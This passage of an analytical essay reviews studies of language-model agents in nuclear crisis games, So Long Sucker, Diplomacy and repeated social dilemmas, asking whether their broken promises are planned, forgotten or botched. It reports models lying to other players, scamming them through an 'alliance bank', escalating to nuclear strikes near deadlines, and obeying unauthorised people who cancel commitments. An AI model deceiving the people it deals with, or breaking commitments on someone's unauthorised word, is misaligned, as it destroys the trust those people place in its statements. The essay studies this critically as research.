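Nine of Payne's games had only a general limit of 40 turns, while the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The deadlines affected GPT-5.2 far more than the other models. Its average action rose from 78 points, close to a major conventional assault, to 200, above the forward deployment of tactical nuclear weapons. It lost all four open-ended games against other models and won six of the eight with a deadline. If its six wins had been distributed at random among those twelve games, all six would have been in deadline games only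 about 3 per cent of the time. Payne warns, however, that 21 games are too few for robust statistics on every finding.

He interprets the change as one conditional strategy. Restraint avoids a catastrophe and leaves time to recover as long as there is always another turn, but it no longer helps once defeat is about to become final. The best support for this is a contest over mineral deposits in which the side with more territory at turn 15 would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", and won with a limited nuclear strike. The scenario had not encouraged it to use nuclear weapons.

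But under the same strategy, GPT-5.2 should also have attacked late in the game it played against a copy of itself. Both copies knew about the 40-turn limit, and one lost territory slowly throughout and finished 0.48 points behind, yet neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. On turn 40 of a game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 still aimed to reverse its territorial deficit "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment". It may not have known that the balance of territory at turn 40 would decide these games, or it may have thought that a narrow defeat did not justify a nuclear attack.

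The scenarios also differed in their wording, not just their deadlines. One prompt stated that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another described the destruction of the regime and stated that "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 may have responded to this language rather than to the shortage of time, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the two. He also writes that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike scenario when no deadline was enforced. That would help to separate them, but his list of open-ended games includes none from that scenario.

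Earlier OpenAI models did not respond to time in this way. 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* covers a study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate with or betray each other. OpenAI's models were much less likely to betray their partner near the end of the game, when a betrayer has the least to lose.

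In Payne's most dramatic case, a 20-turn game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 faced the destruction of its regime. It showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear attack on turn 19. Payne writes that it "weaponized" its reputation for restraint, though elsewhere he leaves open whether it meant to. The details suggest a plan much shorter than 18 turns. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 signalled an expanded nuclear campaign (725 points) and chose that action, so its signal for the decisive move was honest. The accident rule then raised the attack to all-out nuclear war. In the reasoning that Payne quotes, GPT-5.2 cited concerns about being behind on territory and about its position on turn 20, and did not mention having lulled Gemini.

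An accident also caused GPT-5.2's only other all-out nuclear war, after it had chosen a final warning (950 points). *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Payne for glossing over this when he writes that GPT "proved willing to reach 1000".

A single set of priorities could still explain both the passivity and the aggression. An agent might rank nuclear war as worse than a slow defeat but better than a final and catastrophic one. It would then hold back in most open-ended games and attack near a deadline. Payne suggests that OpenAI's training, which rewards answers that human raters judge harmless, may have produced this ranking, though he can't confirm this from outside the company. On this reading, GPT-5.2 had one strategy but was not simply trying to win, since it kept choosing restraint in games it was losing, under rules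 that reward escalation.

### So Long Sucker

In So Long Sucker, a game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950, players need allies to survive, but only the last one left wins. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026) is a hobbyist's report on 162 games between Gemini 3 Flash and three open models, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. It reports 107 cases in which a model's private written thoughts contradicted its public message. In one, Gemini told Yellow "let's work together!" while planning to ally with Blue to eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue.

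That is planned deception, but the plan has only two steps, and the game makes it obvious that an alliance can't last. The count of contradictions is also questionable, because Apart Research's *Deception Scales*, a results page for the project, attributes nine of them to GPT-OSS but records that GPT-OSS never used the tool for private thoughts.

The rankings reversed as the games grew longer. In games with three chips per player, which took about 17 turns, GPT-OSS won 67 per cent and Gemini 9 per cent. With seven chips and about 54 turns, Gemini won 90 per cent and GPT-OSS 10 per cent. The author argues that Gemini's manipulation compounds over time. However, only the long games in this comparison had messages. In silent games alone, Gemini still rose from 9 to 70 per cent and GPT-OSS fell from 67 to 20, so broken promises can't explain most of the reversal. Gemini may just be better at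 longer games. The published percentages suggest that each seven-chip setting had only about ten games.

Gemini's tactics changed with its opponents. Against other models, it offered to hold their chips in an "alliance bank", then closed the bank and kept the chips. In 16 games between copies of itself, it never mentioned the bank and instead proposed taking turns fairly. Gemini could have been adapting its methods to the same aim, but copies of one model may also agree easily because they write alike.

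An update to *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* added 605 games in which one human faced three models, and the humans won 88 per cent of them. Kimi K2 wrote 21,040 private thoughts, many of them about alliances and future moves, yet won only 3.5 per cent of the games. One likely reason is that it misread the board so badly that it would usually lose even when trying to win. A reader who commented on the author's LessWrong post, *So Long Sucker*, had played the game's default model, apparently Kimi, and reported that it kept getting wrong who held which chips and claimed that players were out when everyone was still in the game.

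## The view that memory and software fail, not the pursuit of the goal

An agent can try to win throughout a game and still play incoherently, as Kimi K2 may have done when it lost track of the chips in So Long Sucker. The third explanation extends this to Diplomacy and bargaining in general. On this view, the agent has a steady goal, but its orders don't match its plans because it works from a crowded description of the board, has a poor record of its earlier plans and knows little about how to play.

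The best argument for the view comes from experiments that keep the model and its goal fixed and change only the description of the board, the notes the model receives or the software that helps it plan. If the agent then carries out its plans, it did not lack the goal before, because nobody gave it a new one. Goal-directedness means using the abilities one has, so a lack of ability does not count against it.

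This argument works only if the change does not also supply the goal. The guide that helped GPT-4o in *SPIN-Bench* fails this test because it also restated the goal. The change must also improve coherence, not just results. If a chess program chose all of a beginner's moves, the beginner would win more games, but those wins would not be evidence of what the beginner wanted.

### Cicero

Meta's Cicero was an early attempt to use software to keep messages and orders consistent. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, writes the messages and a separate planning program chooses the orders. The team trained the language model on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games between humans.

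Cicero first predicts every player's likely orders from the board and the conversations so far. Its planner then refines these predictions, using how strong each order is and how often humans play such orders, and picks the best orders for Cicero in response. To compare options, the planner simulates the resulting position and estimates its worth with a value model trained by having the program play against itself.

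The planner passes its decision to the language model as an "intent", a set of orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. Cicero's orders are the ones it really plans to give, and the recipient's are whichever plausible orders would help Cicero most. The language model bases its message on the intent. Suppose Cicero plays Austria, and Italy asks for help moving from Greece to Bulgaria. If the intent includes an Austrian support order from Serbia, the language model might write that it has ordered Serbia to support the move.

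To teach the model this link, Bakhtin and colleagues had to label each human message with the orders it implied. The orders that players went on to give were unreliable labels, because players lie and change their minds. The team therefore trained another model to predict orders from conversations that seemed truthful, and had it label each message as if the conversation had ended there. On a small test set, these labels matched the content of the messages 97 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a simpler method.

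The language model writes several candidate messages, and filters remove those that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would be strategically harmful. According to Meta, the filters include classifiers trained to distinguish human messages from machine-written ones.

Cicero recomputes its intents every time it sends or receives a message, and it plays the latest ones at the end of the turn. The same planner produces its promises and its orders, so it does not have to remember a promise when it writes its orders. But a message that was honest when sent can still become a broken promise if a later conversation changes the plan.

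Cicero also planned less far ahead than its results might suggest. Its planner chose intents for the current turn only. The intents for later turns came from a model that imitates human play, and the value model did not take the dialogue into account. Conversation therefore affected Cicero's planning by changing its predictions of players' orders for that turn. If Cicero broke a promise to Italy, its estimate of the resulting position did not include Italy's likely distrust in later years.

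Messages were more coherent when the language model was given a plan. Diplomacy experts rated unfiltered messages written for 126 situations and judged 76 per cent consistent with the planned orders when the model was given neither the board nor an intent, 83 per cent when it was given the board, and 93 per cent when it was given both. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that players had only five minutes per turn, which probably favoured the computer by leaving less time for negotiation.

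Later assessments credit the planner with most of this success. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that Cicero wins most of its games but found that it had not mastered communication and persuasion. The paper lists consistency between messages and actions, which Cicero's intents were meant to provide, among the things a system would still need to do so. The computer scientist Jonathan Gratch had earlier questioned how much the dialogue contributed compared with the planning, in USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Meta's algorithm tackles both language and strategy in a classic board game*.

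Cicero is good evidence that software can make a language model's messages fit a plan. But it gives little reason to think the language model had a goal all along, because the planner chose the orders and the value model supplied the measure of success. The language model only had to express decisions the planner had already made.

### Richelieu

Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024) returned planning to the language model in *Richelieu*. Their agent, also called Richelieu, needs no records of human games. It runs on a general model such as GPT-4 or Llama 3, with software that divides each turn into steps and maintains a memory.

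The model begins each turn by judging which powers are allies or enemies and what each intends. It then sets sub-goals, such as containing a strong rival or expanding in a certain direction, to connect its next orders to the long-term aim of winning. Guan and colleagues added this step because they had observed that language models tend to favour short-term gains over long-term ones.

Before it settles on a sub-goal, the agent searches its memory for turns with a similar position and sub-goal. Each turn has a score for how well its sub-goal worked out. A high score encourages the agent to continue with its plan, and a low one encourages it to revise. The software updates the score during the game, but stops once the agent switches to a substantially different sub-goal. For example, if France decides to contain Germany in 1903 and turns on Italy in 1906, its losses in Italy will not count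 against the plan to contain Germany.

When another player makes a claim, the agent compares it with that player's apparent aims and record of honesty, and with similar past cases. After negotiating, it writes its orders and stores the turn in memory. It can also build up this memory in advance through self-play, in which copies of the agent control all seven powers.

Guan and colleagues measured what each part contributes by starting with a basic model and adding the parts one after another. Three powers used the tested version and four used Cicero. In the table, a defeat means that the power was eliminated or another power won.

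| Part added | Wins | Defeats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| Judging other players | 0.7% | 87.5% |
| Sub-goals | 3.3% | 65.3% |
| Negotiation steps | 3.8% | 57.3% |
| Memory and reflection | 5.2% | 48.7% |
| Self-play | 6.7% | 44.4% |

The win rates are low because each is an average for one of seven powers, and because more than half of the games between the full agent and Cicero had no outright winner.

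Memory, reflection and self-play together raised Richelieu's win rate from 3.8 to 6.7 per cent, while the long-term goal stayed the same. This fits the view that the agent had the goal but lacked experience to draw on. The gain also appeared with another model, Llama 3, where Richelieu's win rate went from 2.3 percentage points below Cicero's to almost equal as its self-play memory grew.

The largest gain, however, came from sub-goals, which are harder to classify. The basic model may have been pursuing victory and needed only a prompt to work out the intermediate steps, or it may have had no aims that lasted beyond the current turn until the software prompted it for some. Adding sub-goals would improve play in either case. Knowing how often the agent's orders served its stated sub-goals with and without the memory would help, but the table records only results. Memory might also have made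 a bigger difference if it had been added before sub-goals.

Three Richelieu agents played against four built with AutoGPT, a general-purpose harness that has a model break a goal into tasks. Each Richelieu power won 9.1 per cent of the games on average, and each AutoGPT power won 1.6 per cent. If both ran on the same model, the difference must have come from the software.

Richelieu's victory over Cicero is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. When four Richelieu powers played three Cicero powers, the average win rate was 6.8 per cent for each Richelieu power and 6.0 per cent for each Cicero power. Guan and colleagues typically played 1,000 games per test. If they did so here, Richelieu would have won 273 of the 454 games with a winner. It would be expected to win about 259 if the two were equally strong, and chance could easily produce that gap.

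### Longer memories and shorter foresight

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that a longer record of the game often makes agents play worse, though it should help if they play badly because they remember too little. They had copies of the same model play four repeated games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and a trust game. In each, the players do best overall if they cooperate, but one of them can gain more in a single round by not cooperating.

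Liu and colleagues tested seven open models and varied how many past rounds an agent could see, from 0 to 80. The prompts told the agents to aim for the highest long-term total and to expect another round with a probability of, for example, 99 per cent. They describe games of 500 rounds, far longer than usual if each round really had a 1 per cent chance of being the last. The stated probability therefore seems to have influenced what the agents expected more than how long the games lasted.

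An agent that believes this probability should always give weight to future rounds, because it can expect about 99 more (0.99 / 0.01) however many it has played. Suppose each player earns 3 points per round when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, while a player who cooperates alone gets 0. After a run of mutual defection, an agent that offers to cooperate loses 1 point if the other player does not respond. If the offer restores cooperation for good, the agent gains 2 points a round for about 99 rounds. Even with a 1 per cent chance of success, the offer is worth making, because the expected gain is about 2 points.

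Many of the models did not behave this way when they had a long history. Cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 model-game pairings. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when it could see two rounds and 21 per cent when it could see 80. Some declines were much smaller, such as Mistral-7B's drop from 38 to 35 per cent in the trust game. Removing all memory did not solve this, because most models cooperated very little in the public goods and trust games when they could not see any past rounds. They usually cooperated most with a history of five rounds or fewer.

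A long record can make an agent plan less far ahead because it preserves every accidental defection. If a player defects by accident in 2 per cent of rounds, a two-round history will contain no defections 96 per cent of the time (0.98²), but an 80-round history will contain none only about 20 per cent of the time (0.98⁸⁰). The agent retaliates, its retaliation enters the record, and the text fills up with defections. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their input, and the agent now devotes more of its written reasoning to past betrayals and less to the future, even though the future is as long as before.

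The agents' explanations are consistent with this view. Liu and colleagues compared how often the agents used words about the long term with how often they used words about past events and risk. With 80 rounds of history, the share of forward-looking words was 0.50 in the pairings that stayed cooperative and 0.34 in those that did not. Words of cooperation became rarer, while words of suspicion stayed about as frequent.

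In another test, agents with two rounds of history played against agents with 80. The agents with the longer history cooperated less than their partners in the same game. For Llama-4-Scout in the trust game, the gap was 28 percentage points. This makes it unlikely that the game had simply gone badly for both.

In one of two interventions that restored cooperation, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds of the trust game with invented records of mutual cooperation. All five models tested then cooperated much more, although the history was as long as before. The content of the record, not just its length, must therefore have caused much of the decline. But even a well-informed agent would have more reason to cooperate with a partner who seems to have cooperated consistently, so the result does not show that the agent's long-term goal had been intact.

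The other intervention was fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on explanations that emphasised long-term benefits, taken from the public goods game. They then tested it on all four games. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices.

| Game | 2 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible | 80 rounds, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
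| Prisoner's dilemma | 96.9 | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Public goods | 74.9 | 50.3 | 99.9 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 25.2 | 16.6 | 95.9 |
| Trust game | 37.8 | 34.8 | 100.0 |

The improvement carried over to games outside the training examples, which suggests that the model learned more than a particular move. However, 98 per cent of the selected explanations ended in a decision to cooperate, so the training may have taught Mistral-7B to value cooperation instead of helping it pursue the goal it already had. Training it on equally cooperative explanations that never mention the future would help to show which happened.

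Agents also tended to sustain cooperation better when they gave their decisions without written reasoning. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time without reasoning and 7 per cent of the time with it, in the game where this difference was largest for that model. Liu and colleagues picked the most extreme game for each model in this comparison, so the typical effect is smaller.

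These findings support the view that memory can cause incoherent play even when an agent's instructions stay the same. They also fit the rival view that agents hold a goal only until something else in the prompt displaces it. A long record might mislead an agent with a firm long-term goal into expecting betrayal, but the agent should still write about the long term when it decides how to respond. The drop in forward-looking language suggests that the goal itself had less influence, though word counts are a crude measure.

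### Prompts that demand attack

Some of the Diplomacy results support the same view as the memory experiments. Duffy and colleagues had noticed that the orders of earlier turns influenced models, so they removed the order history from the prompt for writing orders. In repeated replays of one phase, with Devstral-Small playing every power, this change clearly raised the share of orders that succeeded. Repeating the legal moves in a short list and explaining support orders with 12 examples also helped, and the three changes worked best together.

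These changes come closest to what the argument requires because none of them gives the model a new goal. But the tests measure whether orders succeed, and an order succeeds if the game engine carries it out, whether or not it serves a plan. France's order to move an army from Burgundy back to Paris would count as a success even if it abandoned an attack on Munich. Removing the history also removes evidence about which players have kept their word. A better test would compare the orders with the intentions in the model's summary, with and without the history.

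Duffy and colleagues' other prompt changes had larger effects but are harder to interpret. Small models often ordered most of their units to hold, so they wrote three increasingly aggressive versions of the prompt. The figures below are the percentage of Mistral-Small's orders that were holds.

| Prompt | Main change | Holds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 58.9% |
| Version 1 | Ranks the types of order, with the model's own attacks first | 45.8% |
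| Version 2 | Urges risk-taking and explains that failed attacks still tie down enemies | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | Insists on attack and adds more examples of support orders | 24.1% |

Duffy and colleagues also had Devstral-Small play France with the baseline prompts and with version 3 of the prompts. Its wins rose from 3 of 10 games to 9 of 10, and it captured nearly twice as many centres. If the prompts had made no difference, a difference in wins at least this large would occur about 2 per cent of the time.

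A defender of the third view would see this as very strong evidence. The baseline prompts already set the goal of 18 supply centres, so the stated goal stayed the same while the model's play improved greatly. Some of the improvement was clearly in skill, since the success rate of moves rose with each prompt version and Mistral-Small's support orders succeeded more often with version 3. Examples can teach a model to write a valid support order, which an instruction to attack does not do.

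However, version 3 may have given the model a goal rather than helped it pursue one it already had. Its prompt states "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE" and requires the model to list the centres it will capture, with the note that the number "must be >0". A model that only follows instructions will attack more after reading this, even if it is not pursuing 18 centres. It also gets a new target every turn, so it does not have to keep one from the turn before.

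The sizes of the drops give this reply some support. Version 2 explained why a failed attack can still be useful, which a player who wanted to win but knew little about the game would need to know. It lowered the share of holds by only 5 percentage points, while version 3, with its absolute demands, lowered it by almost 17. But version 3 also added examples of support orders, and version 2 urged the model to take risks, so neither version isolates the effect of knowledge or of pressure.

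The wins are not conclusive evidence of planning either, because almost any sustained attack, even an unplanned one, might succeed against opponents as passive as these small models.

A position in which attacking is a mistake would separate the two explanations. Suppose France has 17 centres, and its army in Marseilles can take an undefended eighteenth. Its only other nearby army is in Paris, which a lone German unit is about to attack. If the Paris army holds, France wins. If it joins the advance, Germany takes Paris and France stays on 17. Researchers could replay this turn many times with the version 3 prompt. An agent that uses the advice to win should leave the army in Paris, despite the warning against holds, while one that has only adopted the demand to attack should move it.

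## Whether broken promises are forgotten, botched or planned

The three explanations predict different mixes of broken promises. If agents break promises in order to win, most breaks should be planned betrayals. If the cause is memory and software failures, most should be lapses, such as forgotten promises and botched orders. If agents don't keep a goal from one turn to the next, many breaks should be neither planned nor caused by such failures, and should gain the agent nothing.

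### Counting broken promises in Diplomacy

Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models, each playing France in eight full-press games. They used two copies of GPT-4o as judges. The first read France's messages, picked out the promises and sorted them into four types: defence (such as non-aggression pacts), neutrality (staying out of a conflict), offence (joint attacks) and support (backing another power's units). If it found several candidates, the researchers kept the one it identified with the most confidence. The second compared each promise with France's next orders. It could count a promise as broken if France attacked the partner, helped someone else's attack or failed to give promised help.

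On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2 per cent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2 per cent, with Qwen3 and Mistral-Small in between. The first number in each pair below is the percentage of the model's promises that were of that type, and the second is the percentage of those promises that it broke.

| Model | Neutrality | Defence | Offence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8 / 10.4 | 14.7 / 18.9 | 25.2 / 59.8 | 18.3 / 65.8 |
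| Qwen3 | 48.8 / 25.3 | 7.9 / 34.1 | 25.6 / 62.3 | 17.7 / 74.4 |
| Mistral-Small | 31.9 / 23.2 | 27.8 / 28.7 | 5.4 / 78.1 | 35.0 / 76.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 30.4 / 29.9 | 13.3 / 49.3 | 47.9 / 61.6 | 8.4 / 71.8 |

To check the judging, Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o label 50 messages at three temperatures, which are settings for how much randomness goes into a model's answers. The labels agreed 84 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

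κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. With κ = 0.5 and p_o = 0.84, p_e is 0.68, so the judges' agreement was only halfway between chance and perfect. All three judges were GPT-4o, so the check would not reveal a mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently.

The first judge's prompt also defines promises broadly, listing proposals such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as well as conditional offers. The second judge's prompt doesn't include the other player's reply. If France suggests a joint attack on Munich, Russia declines, and France then sensibly doesn't attack, the second judge may record a broken promise. This problem probably affects offence promises most, because joint attacks depend on a partner.

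### Costly promises or difficult orders

Duffy and colleagues think the differences between the types suggest "an emergent understanding of strategic cost". In their view, models make promises that are easy to keep, such as neutrality, and break the ones that would most limit their freedom.

Neutrality promises probably limit a player more than support promises do. A support order occupies one unit for one turn, while a promise of neutrality can rule out attacks by every unit for as long as it lasts. If France stays at peace with Germany, it gives up the chance to capture Munich, Berlin and Kiel. Yet the models kept their neutrality promises far more often than their support promises. The models also didn't all prefer promises that are easy to keep. Mistral-Small promised support more often than anything else, and broke 76 per cent of those promises. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were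 for joint attacks.

Another of their results fits this reading poorly. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points in games without messages but by only 0.65 in games with them, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that negotiated obligations held o3 back. Such obligations would not hold back a model that broke its most restrictive promises. However, o3 was not among the four models whose promises they tracked.

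An alternative explanation is that the models break the promises that are hardest to carry out. To keep a promise of support, a model has to write one exact, legal order, and the harness's list of legal orders omits support for other powers' units. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and small models tend to hold most of their units anyway.

The difference would be large even if promises had no effect on orders. An army in Burgundy can hold or move to any of seven neighbouring provinces, two of which, Munich and the Ruhr, are German. If a model picks one of these eight orders at random, it breaks a promise to leave Germany alone a quarter of the time. It breaks a promise to support an English attack on Belgium every time, because none of the eight is a support order. Models can also choose support orders, but Duffy and colleagues found that few models other than large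 frontier ones do so often.

Invalid orders are part of this reading, but they can't explain the figures alone. The game engine rejected 6 to 14 per cent of the benchmarked models' orders. At the higher rate, a joint attack that needs three valid French orders would fail 36 per cent of the time (1 − 0.86³), but the models broke 60 to 78 per cent of their offence promises. For this reading to hold, orders to support other powers would have to fail much more often than average, or models would have to give up writing them.

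The published figures can't distinguish between the two readings because both predict the same ranking of promise types. The differences between models are a little more informative. Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke offence and support promises at similar rates, but Kimi-K2 broke neutrality and defence promises more than two and a half times as often, which accounts for well over half of the gap between their overall rates. Attacking a partner usually takes a deliberate order, so this gap probably reflects how the two models choose to play. It doesn't show that Kimi-K2 planned to break its word, because a model that attacks more will hit more of its partners even if it pays no attention to its promises.

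Researchers could test whether a model's promises influence its orders by comparing each promise with orders the same model gave in a similar position where it had made no such promise. If Kimi-K2 "breaks" these mismatched promises just as often as its real ones, the real promises had no effect on its orders.

Duffy and colleagues may already have better evidence in the intentions that each model stated in its summaries, but they do not report these for the broken promises. They also do not report the second judge's guesses at motives. These could include "chaotic", which meant that the break had no strategic or verbal backing.

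### Promises that last longer than a turn

The second judge checked each promise only against the next orders. The promise was then at most three rounds of messages old, and the model had just summarised the negotiation. Forgetting should be rarest under these conditions, so the check can't measure how often models forget promises over many turns.

Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 10.4 per cent of its neutrality promises on this measure. If a pact carried the same risk every turn, it would have about a 52 per cent chance of lasting three years, or six movement turns (0.896⁶), but the check would still give 10.4 per cent because it covers only one turn. The check can also overcount broken promises. If France promises in spring to support England in autumn, the judge may count the promise as broken because the spring orders do not include the support.

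Such a check can miss a later attack, as happened in one game that Duffy and colleagues describe in detail. In autumn 1906, Kimi-K2, playing France, told Italy to pull back two armies. In return, France would move its army from Piedmont to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone, and it offered the prospect of "peace with a secure Italian boot". Italy complied, but in spring 1908 France invaded from Tuscany. Comparing the 1906 message with the 1906 orders would not reveal the invasion.

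This case is hard to classify even with the diary. Duffy and colleagues call it "calculated aggression", but the diary passage they print explains why France should move to Rome and never mentions the agreement. France may have decided to break its word, or it may have stopped taking the agreement into account. On a strict reading, France might not have broken any promise, because it had promised only one move and a discussion.

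### Lies written into the plan

By contrast, Shi and colleagues (ICML 2026) had agents in repeated games write their private plans before announcing anything. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick in six games, with five agents per group and 20 runs of ten rounds. After each round, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each of the others.

In the diner's dilemma, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. Switching to the expensive dish gives a diner 5 more points of enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill, but the diner's share of that increase is only 1.2. The diner therefore gains 3.8 points whatever the others order. If all five order the expensive dish, though, each ends up with 2 points, compared with 3 if they all order the cheap one. A diner does best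 by ordering the expensive dish while persuading the others to order the cheap one.

In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage of announcements the agents broke. The second is the percentage of those breaks that were already in the private plan. Every agent in a group ran on the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97 / >99 | 27 / 98 | 98 / >99 |
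| El Farol bar (pays only if under half go) | 49 / 32 | 37 / 74 | 99 / 100 |
| Tragedy of the commons (overfishing ruins all) | 74 / 54 | 54 / 89 | 10 / 28 |
| Volunteer's dilemma (someone must volunteer) | 29 / 4.5 | 62 / 44 | 66 / 87 |
| Public goods (all share a common pool) | 26 / 92 | 20 / 92 | 88 / 95 |
| Weakest link (the lowest effort sets the reward) | 15 / 76 | 0 / – | 25 / 75 |

In the games where agents broke their promises most often, they had already planned over 90 per cent of the breaks. Across all 18 pairings of model and game, the published shares imply that about 79 per cent were planned. Forgetting cannot explain these breaks, because the prompt for the final choice repeats the agent's plan and announcement. Botched orders are also unlikely, since the agent only has to name one of two options or a number from 0 to 5.

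GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma is the main exception. In this game, a volunteer gets nothing and the others get 1 point each, but everyone loses 5 if nobody volunteers. GPT-5.2 broke 29 per cent of its announcements but had planned hardly any of these breaks. The agents announce in turn, so an agent that offers to volunteer may no longer be needed once others have offered too. Many of these breaks may therefore be sensible changes of plan.

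The same game shows that agents do not always follow their written plans. In about 20 per cent of cases, GPT-5.2 planned to announce one action and take another, but in more than 90 per cent of those cases it took the action it had announced. Across all the games, however, agents carried out about 90 per cent of the lies they planned.

Some planned lies were also incoherent because they didn't serve the agent's goal. The prompts told every agent to maximise its own payout. Llama's agents nearly always announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which lost them 3.8 points a round with no obvious benefit from the lie. In the El Farol game, they announced that they would go to the bar, but almost all of them stayed at home and earned nothing, although any one of them could have earned 10 points by going.

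Claude lied less once its agents had seen one another lie. In the diner's dilemma, it broke every announcement in the first round and only 6 per cent in the second. It kept ordering the expensive dish but mostly announced this honestly, which looks more like a response to lost credibility than a new willingness to cooperate.

The models also seem to respond differently to announcements. In a group with four Claude agents, a single Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced it, and earned 0.02 points a round while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues conclude that some models treat an announcement as binding and others as cheap talk, a signal that has no direct effect on payoffs and binds nobody.

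The experiment shows that models often break their word on purpose even when they could easily keep it, but not how common this is in Diplomacy. The same model's rate varied enormously from game to game, and Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for other settings. The experiment included none of the four models that Duffy and colleagues tracked. Its private planning prompt also has the agent state its intended action and its public announcement separately, which may itself give the agent the idea of lying. The Duffy harness has no such step before agents send messages.

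### Silence about a promise

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* gives reason to doubt that an agent has forgotten a promise just because its reasoning never mentions it. In the paper's one-shot games, each model was assigned an announcement, which was stated in the prompt for its final choice. The nine models still broke the announcement in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. GPT-5.1 scored the reasoning behind 20,428 of these breaks from 1 (no mention of the announcement) to 5 (strategic awareness of the deception). For most models, the majority of breaks scored low.

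These models could see the promise, so their failure to mention it is weak evidence that they forgot it. The prompt called for only brief reasoning, and the promises may have been easier to ignore because the models had not chosen them. The researchers describe the usual failure as unreflective payoff optimisation, meaning that the model picks the action with the best payoff without considering that it contradicts the promise.

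This result seems to conflict with the high rates of planned deception that Shi and colleagues found. The difference may come from the prompts. A model that has to write down both its intended action and its announcement will leave a visible plan when it lies, while a model that only has to act and briefly explain itself may not. Researchers could test this by running the repeated games without the planning stage and comparing how often agents break their word.

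The one-shot games also let researchers identify mistakes without relying on the agent's reasoning. They classified each broken promise by whether it helped or hurt the agent and the group, assuming that everyone else kept their word. When agents could break a promise in a way that helped neither themselves nor the group, they did so 19.3 per cent of the time. Many of these cases came from the fishing game, where agents caught more than they had announced and made the lake collapse. Some were probably arithmetic errors. Others may have been failed gambles, such as a player refusing to volunteer in the hope that someone else would.

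### Forgetting without a reason to cheat

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, studied promises in a setting where the agent gains nothing by breaking them. The agent works in a simulated office chat, where it might promise a colleague to book a room once the agenda is final, then handle unrelated messages until the agenda is ready. In some runs, nobody mentions the promise again, so if the agent doesn't book the room, a cancellation can't be the reason.

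When given no instructions on who may cancel a promise, Llama-3.1-8B dropped 64 per cent of these uncancelled promises, GPT-6 Luna 36 per cent, Qwen3.8-27B 31 per cent, GPT-6.1 Sol 17 per cent, and the other two models 8 per cent each. But some of these failures were not forgetting either. In one of the six task types, the agent had promised to post an announcement but did not have the text, and three models asked for it instead of posting. That task type may account for all of GPT-6.1 Sol's dropped promises, since 17 per cent is about one in six.

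The promise came due after one step in some runs and after twenty in others. In runs where someone commented on the promise, the longer delay raised Llama's odds of dropping it about fifteenfold, but Gemma-4-12B and GPT-6 Luna dropped fewer promises after the longer delay. These runs mix forgetting with reactions to the comments, so they do not isolate the effect of time, but they do not support the idea that all models forget more as a promise gets older.

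In other runs, the colleague who was owed the booking cancelled the promise. Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged this but booked the room anyway in 69 per cent of these runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol never did. But when a different colleague with no authority over the booking told GPT-6.1 Sol to drop the promise, it did so in 83 per cent of runs. Wei and colleagues attribute the first error to losing track of the promise's status and the second to deference to whoever spoke last.

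Both errors have counterparts in Diplomacy. Suppose France has promised to help England in Belgium. If England then tells France that it no longer needs the help, France can move its army elsewhere without breaking the promise, but a judge that sees only the promise and the order will count the move as a betrayal. If Italy instead falsely tells France that England no longer needs the help, and France believes it and moves its army, France has broken its promise because it was misled.

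Wei and colleagues also gave the agents a ledger in which to record each promise, the person owed it and its current status. With the ledger, Qwen3.5-9B carried out cancelled promises in 6 per cent of runs, compared with 67 per cent without it. These figures count cancellations by the colleague or a chosen delegate. But without a rule about who could cancel a promise, the models recorded unauthorised cancellations as genuine in 42 to 85 per cent of cases.

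### Remembering to act later

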